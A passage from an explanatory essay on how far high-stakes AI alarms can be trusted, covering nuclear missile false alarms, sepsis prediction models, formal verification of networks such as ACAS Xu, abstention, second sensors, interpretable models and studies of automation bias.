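Three more false alarms followed in 1980, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. NORAD's computers routinely sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally "000", and a faulty 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told Carter in the memorandum *False Missile Alert* (1980) that engineers had changed the program after 3 June to recognise a repeat of the error, but that the change did not immediately identify it when it recurred three days later.

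On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile and then four more. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) attributes the reports to unusual sunlight passing through clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false because he thought the United States would attack with far more than five missiles and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground-based radar also showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The alarm came at a tense time, when the United States was openly planning to station new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

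Better pattern recognition could have helped with only some of these alarms. A trained network might have avoided mistaking the moon, the object over Oregon and the sunlit clouds for missiles. In the alarms of November 1979 and of 1980, the sensors worked correctly and the errors arose later in the system. Even if a perfect classifier had reported no missiles, the test software or the chip would still have put them on the screen.

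Writers disagree about how close the false warnings came to causing a war. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* draws on that Senate report to argue that they did not nearly lead the United States into one. Brown assured Carter that human safeguards left no chance of an irretrievable action, but warned him to expect more false alerts. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, objects that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if relations had been in crisis.

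Seven known false alarms passed without a launch, but that record is statistically compatible with a chance of up to 35 per cent that the next one leads to a launch. The real chance is presumably far lower, and there were other false alarms, since a State Department adviser wrote in 1979 that they were "not a rare occurrence". But there are still too few cases to provide much reassurance, so most of it has to come from knowing how the safeguards worked, as it does in Brown's argument.

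### How reliable a missile alarm would have to be

An alarm that only makes bomber crews start their engines can have a low threshold, because that step takes little effort and can be reversed, while bombers left on the ground in a real attack could be lost. Even this step carries some risk. In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might read data on an American alert as preparation for an attack and respond in kind, and an official could not promise that they wouldn't.

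With missiles, launching on a false alarm is worse than holding back during a real attack. A launch on a false alarm starts a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. A country that holds back during a real attack may lose some of its weapons and perhaps its leaders, but it does not cause the attack. If a government regards a mistaken launch as 99 times worse than a missed chance to launch in time, the threshold for launching is a 99 per cent probability that the attack is real.

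If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, the system detects every one, and false alarms occur once a century, then in the long run there are ten false alarms for each correct one. Any given alarm therefore has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. For the alarm alone to justify 99 per cent certainty, false alarms would have to occur less than about once in 99,000 years. Demonstrating that would take roughly 300,000 years without a false alarm.

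The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If a crisis raised the annual chance of attack to 1 in 10, 91 per cent of the same system's alarms would be correct. Nobody has the records needed to estimate either number. Leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm when tension is high.

No country has ever faced a nuclear missile attack, so nobody has been able to measure how often a warning system would miss one, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 100 per cent. Engineers can count how often satellites detect the exhaust plumes of real test launches, but this doesn't measure how often the whole system would recognise an attack with many launches at once and an enemy trying to hide them. They can also simulate attacks, but if the simulation is wrong about how an enemy would attack, even a million successes won't reveal the error.

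### Deep learning in early warning

Advocates of deep learning in early warning begin with how little time leaders have to decide. The American satellites introduced around 1970 gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles, and in 1979 Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide how to respond. Messmer, writing for the research institute Chatham House, thinks that an AI model could recognise patterns faster than people and analyse the data more comprehensively, giving leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. The same abilities could also provide evidence for restraint. A network that had learned how sunlight affects a satellite's sensors might have given Petrov a better reason for doubt than the age of the equipment.

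The night of 9 November 1979 gives this argument some support. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when a report that other sensors had detected nothing stopped him. Software that collected such reports sooner would have been valuable. But it can only shorten the time people spend gathering and assessing data, because the missiles' flight time is fixed. If officers then spend the time saved trying to work out why an opaque system raised the alarm, the benefit is lost.

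Messmer worries most that a network will report an attack that is not happening and that the operators will have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. She points out that American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were supervising them. She also expects networks to be unreliable in a nuclear crisis because so little crisis data exists to train them on. A network trained mostly on peacetime data would undergo a severe distribution shift in a crisis, when its accuracy matters most.

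She adds that a network's decisions are hard to understand and cannot necessarily be replicated, unlike those of a system that follows fixed rules. This overstates the difference in replicability, since engineers can rerun a frozen network on a recorded input, and NORAD's conventional software produced a failure in 1979 that nobody could reproduce. Her objection that the decisions are hard to understand is stronger. Petrov could weigh the report of five missiles against what he knew about American strategy because the report was simple enough to question. A bare statement that an attack was 97 per cent likely would have given him less to question, especially if he could not tell whether the network had already taken the small number of missiles into account.

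How a country uses the network also affects which errors are dangerous. If the network can only raise alarms, its false alarms matter most, and officers can still compare them with other evidence. If it can cancel alarms, it may prevent a false alarm like the one in 1983, but missing a real attack could suppress a correct warning from another sensor. Nobody could estimate the rate of such misses from real attacks, so a country that fears them may ignore the network's finding of no attack when it is most needed.

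Messmer reports that Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and in 2025 she proposed extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states or having leaders make similar declarations on their own. An agreement about launch decisions does not settle how far AI should be used in warning systems. If a president has a few minutes and a neural network is the only source of information, the president could formally make the decision while the network in effect determined it. Messmer does not want to exclude AI from early warning. She thinks it could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it gives leaders more time, and she wants nuclear-armed states to discuss its role and limits.

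### Is a good record enough?

The results for the two Epic models support Isaac Kohane's view that doctors can use a program they do not understand if its error rates are good enough. The simpler model missed most sepsis cases at Michigan, and the more complicated one did better wherever Wong and colleagues compared them. Researchers learned this without explaining any individual score. A hospital that had insisted on the simpler model because it was easier to understand would have made its patients less safe.

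The main objection is that a record covers only the conditions under which it was collected. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software. They consider it imprecise to speak of a program's reliability, because engineers measure its reliability in a particular environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. The 60 per cent sensitivity at a score of 14 comes from Michigan between November 2024 and March 2025. It is little evidence of the sensitivity at that score in Cleveland, and it may stop being accurate in Michigan if the laboratory changes how quickly it returns blood counts.

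For sepsis, a defender of Kohane's view can give the good answer that hospitals should keep measuring. About 370 sepsis cases are enough to estimate a sensitivity near 60 per cent to within five percentage points, and Michigan's hospital saw that many in about five weeks. The hospital could detect a serious decline within a few months and switch the alarm off. Patients whose sepsis the system missed in the meantime would be harmed, but a hospital can limit that harm by having staff watch for sepsis as they did before the alarm.

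This answer fails where events are too rare for anyone to renew the record, as with guns in schools. For missile attacks, no record exists at all. Confidence then has to come from something other than a record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if developers can test a system for only a thousand hours, they can conclude it has an even chance of running a million hours without failure only if they essentially believed that before the test began.

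An explanation of how a network works could in principle justify trusting it on rare events that are missing from its tests. In other branches of engineering, people can trust a design before it has a record partly because they have a well-understood theory of how it behaves. Such a theory has to cover conditions that nobody has tested. Current explanations of deep networks, such as a heat map or a circuit traced for one input, are too narrow to do this, so they can't make up for the missing test data.

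Knowing how people built and labelled a system seems more useful for this purpose than an explanation of any one verdict. Someone who knew that Epic's first model took antibiotic orders as an input, and that its training labels dated sepsis from the doctor's response, could have predicted without opening the model that it would do worse before doctors responded. The Michigan researchers confirmed the problem by measuring performance on scores from before that response. A performance record could have revealed it without any theory, but only if someone had thought to separate the scores from before and after treatment, and someone who knows how the labels were made has a reason to do that.

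When neither testing nor theory could show that a system met a requirement, Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest options: using the system with limited confidence, leaving it out, or openly relaxing the requirement. They regarded the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. In missile warning, a government could relax the requirement by letting a network's alarm wake officials and start checks, but never count as sufficient evidence for a launch. For that role, a rate of one false alarm a year might be low enough, and three years without a false alarm would be enough to demonstrate it.

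## Proofs, abstention, second channels and simpler models

When events are too rare for an alarm to build a long track record, engineers can still limit its errors without understanding the whole network. They can prove that the network never makes a particular error, let it abstain on unfamiliar cases, require a second source of evidence, or replace it with a model that people can read.

### Proving that an error cannot happen

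A proof can cover every input in a region, including infinitely many that nobody will test. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

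Each network takes five measurements, passes them through 300 max(0, …) units, and computes a score for each of five pieces of advice. Four are weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the fifth is "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The network gives the advice with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" is equivalent to an alarm staying silent, so giving it when another aircraft is on a collision course would be a miss.

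Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove that the networks behave correctly in ten kinds of situation. One of their properties is that if an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" never wins. In symbols, for every input with

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

the scores must satisfy

score(clear of conflict) > lowest of the other four scores

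Here ρ is the distance to the intruder in feet, and the v's are the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second. The angles θ and ψ are the intruder's direction and heading, both in radians and relative to the aircraft's own heading. A ψ of 3.14 means the two are flying in opposite directions.

To prove this, a solver searches for an input that breaks the rule and shows that none exists. Suppose a much simpler alarm takes one input, the bearing x of another aircraft, from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and should go off for every bearing. It goes off when z is above zero, where

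z = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

Each of the two units outputs something between 0 and 1, so z is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. That bound is too loose, because it allows both units to output 1 at once. The solver therefore splits all possible bearings into two cases, each of which needs only a short calculation. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs 0 and z is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and z is 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5.

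Each of the 300 units can be on or off, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues' solver avoids most of them by calculating bounds that show some units are always on or always off within the region. It starts from a trial solution, repairs the equations that fail, and splits a unit into two cases only after five repairs. After it had split about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off. The solver proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of computing.

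### What a proof leaves open

Someone has to choose which property to prove, and a proven property may guarantee little. In the head-on case, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. The strongest turn the system can advise, three degrees per second, would move the aircraft about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof guarantees that the system will give some advice, but if the aircraft are at the same height, that advice may come too late to help.

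A property can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower, but the solver found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later accepted this behaviour, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which may have been a turn. Another violation was a real fault in one network, which could contradict the original table after advising a weak left turn, and the researchers planned to retrain it. Even if a network agreed perfectly with the table, showing that following its advice prevents collisions would need a separate proof about how aircraft move.

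Verifiers now handle much larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The largest network had 138 million weights, and the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 each, were among the smaller entries. But what a tool can prove depends on more than the number of weights. For six image classifiers trained specifically to be robust, the same tool reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds per problem on 5 per cent of 60,000 problems.

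Those image problems involve much weaker properties than the ACAS Xu ones. A typical problem is to prove that the verdict on a single photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 2/255 of the brightness range. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances and angles, so an engineer can write down what "directly ahead" means. To prove that a detector never misses a gun, an engineer would need a formula that identifies every photograph with a gun in it, and that formula could replace the detector. Proofs about small changes to 1,000 photographs do not bound the miss rate on new photographs.

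The type of change matters too. *FocusBranch* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which an attacker can alter a limited number of inputs by any amount, and the largest networks in its evaluation have thousands of units.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition returned at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. One tool had 955 such results, and the winner had one. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that others can check.

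Most verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its numbers. Rounding can change the verdict when an input is near the boundary between two verdicts. Some tools can prove properties of the software as it runs, but networks of 64 to 512 units are at the upper limit of what they can handle, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). No proof about a network covers its sensors. If a radar reports an intruder at 5,000 feet when it is at 1,600, the network receives an input outside the proven region.

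### Explanations with a proof

The same solvers can produce explanations of single verdicts. Attribution methods give each input a score without any guarantee. A formally verified explanation is a set of inputs such that, if they stay fixed, no change of up to ε in the others can alter the verdict.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) illustrates this with a small breast-cancer classifier that has nine inputs. The algorithm frees the inputs one at a time. With ε set at 0.6, the solver proves that the first five can all vary together without changing the verdict. When the sixth also varies, the solver finds a counterexample, so the sixth belongs to the explanation. It runs out of time on the seventh. Older methods would add the seventh to the explanation too, which can make explanations of large networks uselessly long. The new method labels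 it "unknown" and lets it vary in later steps. The solver then finds counterexamples for the eighth and ninth. The final explanation has three inputs that demonstrably matter and one that might. The method has produced explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of units.

Such an explanation can distinguish the two intrusion alarms that had identical Shapley values. Suppose ε is large enough to remove a sign. In the both-signs alarm, removing either the login or the download stops the alarm, so the explanation must contain both. In the either-sign alarm, either one is enough, and which one the algorithm reports depends on the order in which it frees them.

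In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) aim their proof at the worst errors, such as a car misreading a stop sign as a 60 kph limit. The method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that error, then looks for the largest group of top-ranked pixels that can change by ε without "60 kph" scoring higher than "stop". The proof doesn't cover changes to the remaining pixels.

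All these proofs concern whether a verdict is stable, and a wrong verdict can also be stable. For example, a solver might prove that Omnilert's network would still have wrongly flagged the student in Baltimore County if every pixel had been slightly different.

### Declining to judge

A network computes a score for any input, however strange. To abstain, or withhold a verdict, a system therefore needs a separate way to recognise inputs it can't judge. Conformal prediction does this by ranking the new case among past cases on a measure of strangeness that engineers choose. If the new case comes from the same source as the past ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has only about a 5 per cent chance of being among the strangest 5 per cent.

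Engineers can also use the ranking to assign labels. They compare a case with past events and past non-events separately, and keep each label for which the case is not too strange. The labels kept then include the true one at least about 95 per cent of the time for both events and non-events, whichever network they use. If they pool all past cases into one ranking, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. When events make up 1 per cent of cases, a system could exclude the correct label for every event and still keep the correct label 99 per cent of the time.

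*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a deep network that predicts sepsis every hour and can abstain. COMPOSER compares its internal representation of a patient's data with two stored sets of examples, one septic and one non-septic. For each set, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual for that set as the new patient. If both shares are below 5 per cent, it marks the case "indeterminate".

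The researchers trained it at one hospital system and tested it at another. The table compares it with an ordinary network in the second system's intensive-care units. The row for a 20-bed unit is calculated from the first row.

| | COMPOSER | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.043 | 0.296 |
| False alarms a day in a 20-bed unit | 21 | 142 |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 67.0% |
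| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.910 |

COMPOSER's sensitivity there was 78.9 per cent when the researchers counted by hour. It raised at least one alarm in the period before sepsis for 91.3 per cent of the patients who developed the condition.

Abstention probably doesn't account for all of the drop in false alarms, because COMPOSER also gives less weight to old measurements, which the ordinary network does not. The paper also reports that 23 per cent of the ordinary network's alarms were correct, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Only about 3 per cent of the hours were septic, and the network raised 0.296 false alarms per hour, so at most about 9 per cent of its alarms could have been correct even if it had caught every septic hour. The figures may have been counted in different ways, but the sevenfold reduction is less certain than it looks until someone explains the gap.

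### The patients without a verdict

In the intensive-care groups, COMPOSER declined 25 to 28 per cent of non-septic hours and 12 to 14 per cent of septic ones. In emergency departments, it declined 14 to 16 per cent of non-septic hours and 7 to 10 per cent of septic ones. These shares are well above 5 per cent, presumably because the researchers chose the stored examples partly for having few missing measurements, so ordinary patients often looked unusual by comparison. In a typical group, COMPOSER declined every septic hour for about 1 per cent of septic patients.

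At any moment, then, about five patients in a 20-bed intensive-care unit have no verdict. Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how staff should treat them differently from patients with a low score. If the screen shows nothing in either case, a nurse may take a missing verdict to mean "no sepsis". A hospital that handles declined hours this way should count the septic ones as misses. If the 78.9 per cent covers only the hours with a verdict, this would lower it to about 69 per cent.

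When the system abstains, raising no alarm may still be right on average. Judging from the shares declined, only 1 to 2 per cent of declined hours in intensive care were septic, which is below the 4.8 per cent threshold for a cost ratio of 20. But this average covers very different patients. Some have unusual data because of a typing error, and others because nobody has ordered their blood tests yet. The researchers suggest separating such groups and recommending, for example, more laboratory tests for the second. They also suggest tracking how often the system abstains each week, since a rise could indicate that the hospital's patients or records have changed.

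*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (title shortened) describes a later system that sends patients with middling COMPOSER scores to a language model, which considers other diagnoses. These uncertain cases are different from the unfamiliar ones, which COMPOSER declines to score.

Abstention can catch some faults that no test would reveal. The two models of Shakhovska and colleagues differ only in the weight on an input that is zero in every test case, so they also have identical conformal guarantees on the test data. But once that input becomes nonzero in use, a check on incoming data could detect the change. The researchers' monitor, which needs no labels, reduced errors by 28 per cent when they used it to decide when to abstain.

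COMPOSER was introduced in two emergency departments in San Diego in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before its introduction with 1,152 in the five months after. In-hospital mortality in the later period was 9.5 per cent. A statistical model based on the earlier period predicted that it would have been 11.4 per cent (range 9.8 to 13.0) without COMPOSER, so the researchers estimate that 22 more patients survived.

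This is better evidence than an AUROC because it concerns deaths, but it is not a randomised trial. Mortality before the launch was 10.3 per cent, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues, several of whom had built COMPOSER, did not examine patients without sepsis, who would bear the harm of false alarms. They also did not separate the effect of abstention from that of the alarm as a whole.

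### A second source of evidence

A second sensor can make an alarm far more convincing if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose each sensor detects 90 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks when there is no attack. An alarm from one sensor has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.01, or 90. If the errors are independent, the ratios multiply, and alarms from both have a ratio of 8,100. With a base rate of 1 attack in 10,000 checks, one alarm raises the probability of an attack to 0.9 per cent, and two raise it to 45 per cent.

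Now suppose each sensor still has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but some false alarms have a common cause that sets off both sensors at once.

| Share of each sensor's false alarms with a common cause | Likelihood ratio of two alarms | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,100 | 45% |
| 1% | 4,090 | 29% |
| 10% | 750 | 7% |
| 50% | 160 | 1.6% |
| All | 81 | 0.8% |

The likelihood ratio halves if only one false alarm in 100 has a cause common to both sensors, and the second sensor adds nothing if every false alarm has such a cause.

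Testing each sensor alone would not reveal any of this. About 300 harmless trials without a false alarm are enough to show that one sensor's false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent. Multiplying two such rates gives a joint false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, but only if the sensors' errors are independent. To demonstrate that rate directly, engineers would need about 30,000 harmless trials of both sensors together without a joint false alarm.

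Requiring both sensors to agree also lowers sensitivity, from 90 to 81 per cent in this example. Acting on either one would raise it to 99 per cent but nearly double the false alarms. A system can use both rules, waking officials when one sensor triggers but requiring two for any action that is harder to reverse.

American missile warning uses dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two types of sensor that depend on different physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of rocket exhausts, and radars detect echoes from the missiles. Sunlit clouds can cause a false alarm from a satellite but don't produce radar echoes like a missile's, and the moon returns radar echoes but has no exhaust for a satellite to detect. Confirmation takes longer with two sensors because a ground radar can't detect a missile until it has risen above the horizon.

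Different sensors do not help if their reports later pass through the same faulty part, such as the chip that failed in 1980. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs can also share errors, since both may have learned that a gripping hand means a gun. A second camera on the same corridor would film the same crisp bag.

An international group of nuclear regulators, operators and technologists reached a similar view about software that detects anomalies in a plant's live data, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). For high-stakes decisions, the group suggested corroborating the software's output with fixed rules or a physics model, and concluded that explainability alone was insufficient. A physics model is a good check on the network's reasoning, but it will share the network's error if both rely on the same broken thermometer.

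### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well. She argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the network on every input would be a readable replacement for it. An explanation that matches on 90 per cent of inputs is wrong on the other 10 per cent, and users can't tell which those are.

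Rudin's case depends on how often a simple model can match the accuracy of a complex one. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In Florida, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted who would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring program. She also argues that when many different models fit the data equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. D'Amour and colleagues found that different networks can get nearly identical test scores, which supports her premise that many models can fit equally well. But their networks were all equally complicated, so the result doesn't show that a simple model would do as well.

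The evidence for simpler models is best when the data are tables of meaningful measurements, such as blood pressure and age. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with more complex methods for clinical predictions. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, they found no average difference in AUROC. The complex methods did better only in the comparisons with a high risk of bias. Complex models may still do better in some cases. Epic's second sepsis model beat its simpler predecessor, but it also had better training labels. A hospital choosing a sepsis alarm should therefore at least try a simple model on the same data.

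Simple models are harder to build for photographs, because no short rule about individual pixels can recognise a gun. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues built an image network that compares parts of a bird with stored parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. A user can see which stored wing the network matched, but a deep network still computes the similarity, so the user may not know what the two wings have in common. ACAS Xu is an intermediate case. Its inputs are five meaningful numbers, and engineers turned to networks to save memory rather than to gain accuracy.

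The obvious reply to Rudin is that a readable rule can still be wrong. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A rule-learning program found that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

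The project's neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression, because the network had probably learned the same pattern about asthma and might have learned others that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up a separate curve for each measurement and for some pairs of measurements. It was as accurate as the ensembles of decision trees they tried, and doctors could find the asthma term and correct it.

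That repair depended on someone recognising the mistake. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors know about the disease. A high weight on antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model would have looked sensible, so reviewers might not have questioned it.

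## How people respond to alarms and explanations

A doctor who can read every term of a sepsis model, or an officer with two independent sensors, still has to decide how far to follow the machine. Researchers who study how people work with automatic systems divide this decision into compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, as when a nurse goes to the bedside at every sepsis alarm. Reliance, in their narrow sense, means relaxing while the alarm is silent, as when a nurse checks on a patient less often because no alarm has sounded.

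In theory, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are correct (the positive predictive value), and reliance should depend on the share of silences that are correct. False alarms would then slow people's response to alarms without changing what they do during silences. Misses would make people more watchful during silences but no less responsive to alarms.

### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

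Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, as it did in half of the 80 trials. Eight students had no help. The others heard spoken alerts from one of three automatic aids, and the researchers told them in advance which kind of error, if any, to expect from it.

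| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 |

The two imperfect aids were each right in 48 of 80 trials. When the aid prone to false alarms gave an alarm, it was right 56 per cent of the time, and when it stayed silent, it was always right. The aid prone to misses was always right when it gave an alarm and right 56 per cent of the time when it stayed silent.

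Students with the miss-prone aid behaved much as the theory predicts. They accepted all of its alarms and responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect aid. When the aid was silent, they watched the gauge and caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed. This extra watching made them track the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid.

Students with the aid prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alarm, about four times as long as with the perfect aid and almost twice as long as with no aid. They were probably checking the gauge before they responded, but they still accepted 35 per cent of the false alarms.

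During silences, people with the false-alarm-prone aid had the worst tracking of any group, even though their aid never missed a failure and they could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Their average error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. The difference between the two imperfect aids could be chance, but the difference between the false-alarm-prone aid and the perfect one probably isn't. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

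Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may overlook a miss, so false alarms damage trust in the whole system more than misses do. The frequent alerts themselves may also have distracted the students, or the students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alert. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Other studies found a similar asymmetry. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Frequent false alarms drew their gaze towards the raw data and away from their other tasks, but the study was too small to be conclusive. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), how much people relied on silence depended on how trustworthy the alerts were, but the trustworthiness of silence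 did not affect their response to alerts.

These experiments are only a rough guide to hospitals and schools. Failures happened in half of the students' trials, so even the worst aid's alarms were correct far more often than the sepsis alarms at the Tufts hospitals, of which about one in seven were correct. The students also had only about an hour to adapt, while nurses hear alarms for years.

### When false alarms do little harm

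People who hear many false alarms may begin to ignore real ones or respond to them late, a pattern called the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, looked for this effect in records of 495 alerts warning American air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45 per cent of the alerts were false, ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across control centres.

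Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that they left true alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

Controllers may respond differently from the students in the laboratory because they can check alerts more easily. They watch the aircraft on a display they are trained to read, so they can dismiss a false alert with good reason. The students had to work out the value of a confusing gauge while steering a target. If this is the explanation, false alarms should do the most harm when people can't check them quickly, which is often the case when an opaque network warns of something that has not happened yet.

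Any loss of compliance also affects the choice of threshold, because the usual calculation assumes that people act on every alarm. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of events and staff act on 95 per cent of its correct alarms, so that 85.5 per cent of events get a response. Lowering the threshold means the detector catches 95 per cent of events, but after months of extra false alarms staff act on only 80 per cent of the correct ones. The share of events that get a response then falls to 76 per cent.

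### Accepting too much

People can also trust an alarm too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review for nuclear engineers, distinguishes errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction.

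In the clinical studies that Stein cites, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after computer advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. When researchers deliberately gave trainee doctors wrong computer readings of heart traces, the doctors' accuracy fell from 57 to 48 per cent. Pilots who had said they would never shut down an engine because of a false automatic alert did so in a simulator. American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people. A later analysis blamed both unwarranted trust in the system's classification of targets and training that had not stressed independent checks.

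The same kind of advice can also help. In a trial that Stein describes, doctors assessing chest pain with help from the language model GPT-4 improved from 47 to 65 per cent accuracy for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. But a good record can make people check less. Suppose a network is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its users catch four in five of these errors, leaving uncaught errors in 2 per cent of cases. If a better version is wrong in 4 per cent of cases but its users catch three in ten of the errors, uncaught errors rise to 2.8 per cent of cases.

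In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag, so adding more people may not help. Stein also reports that experts are less prone to the bias than novices but not immune. A sense of personal accountability for the decision did reduce both kinds of error, but people can easily lose it when an alert goes to many of them at once.

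### Do explanations help people reject wrong verdicts?

An explanation should be most valuable when the machine is wrong, because it could show the user a reason to disagree. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 American clinicians. They read cases of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from a sound model and some from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays as explanations.

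Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The table gives the changes in percentage points, which Stein also reports.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not protect the clinicians from the biased model. Accuracy was about two points higher with the heat maps, but that difference could easily be chance, as the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may therefore have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have brought accuracy back to the level without AI.

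If a hospital's AI gave biased advice in some cases and sound advice in the rest, these figures suggest that showing only its verdicts would do more harm than good once more than about one in five cases were biased. Adding heat maps would raise that limit to about one in three, but the experiment was too small to confirm the improvement.

Explanations seem to work better when they are easier to check than the verdict itself. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI that suggested an exit. In hard mazes, explanations that were easy to verify made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. In easy mazes, they made little difference, presumably because people could solve the maze almost as quickly as they could check the explanation.

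*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment with 308 people. Adding an explanation to a language model's answer made people more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. People could check the sources and notice the contradictions without knowing how the model worked.

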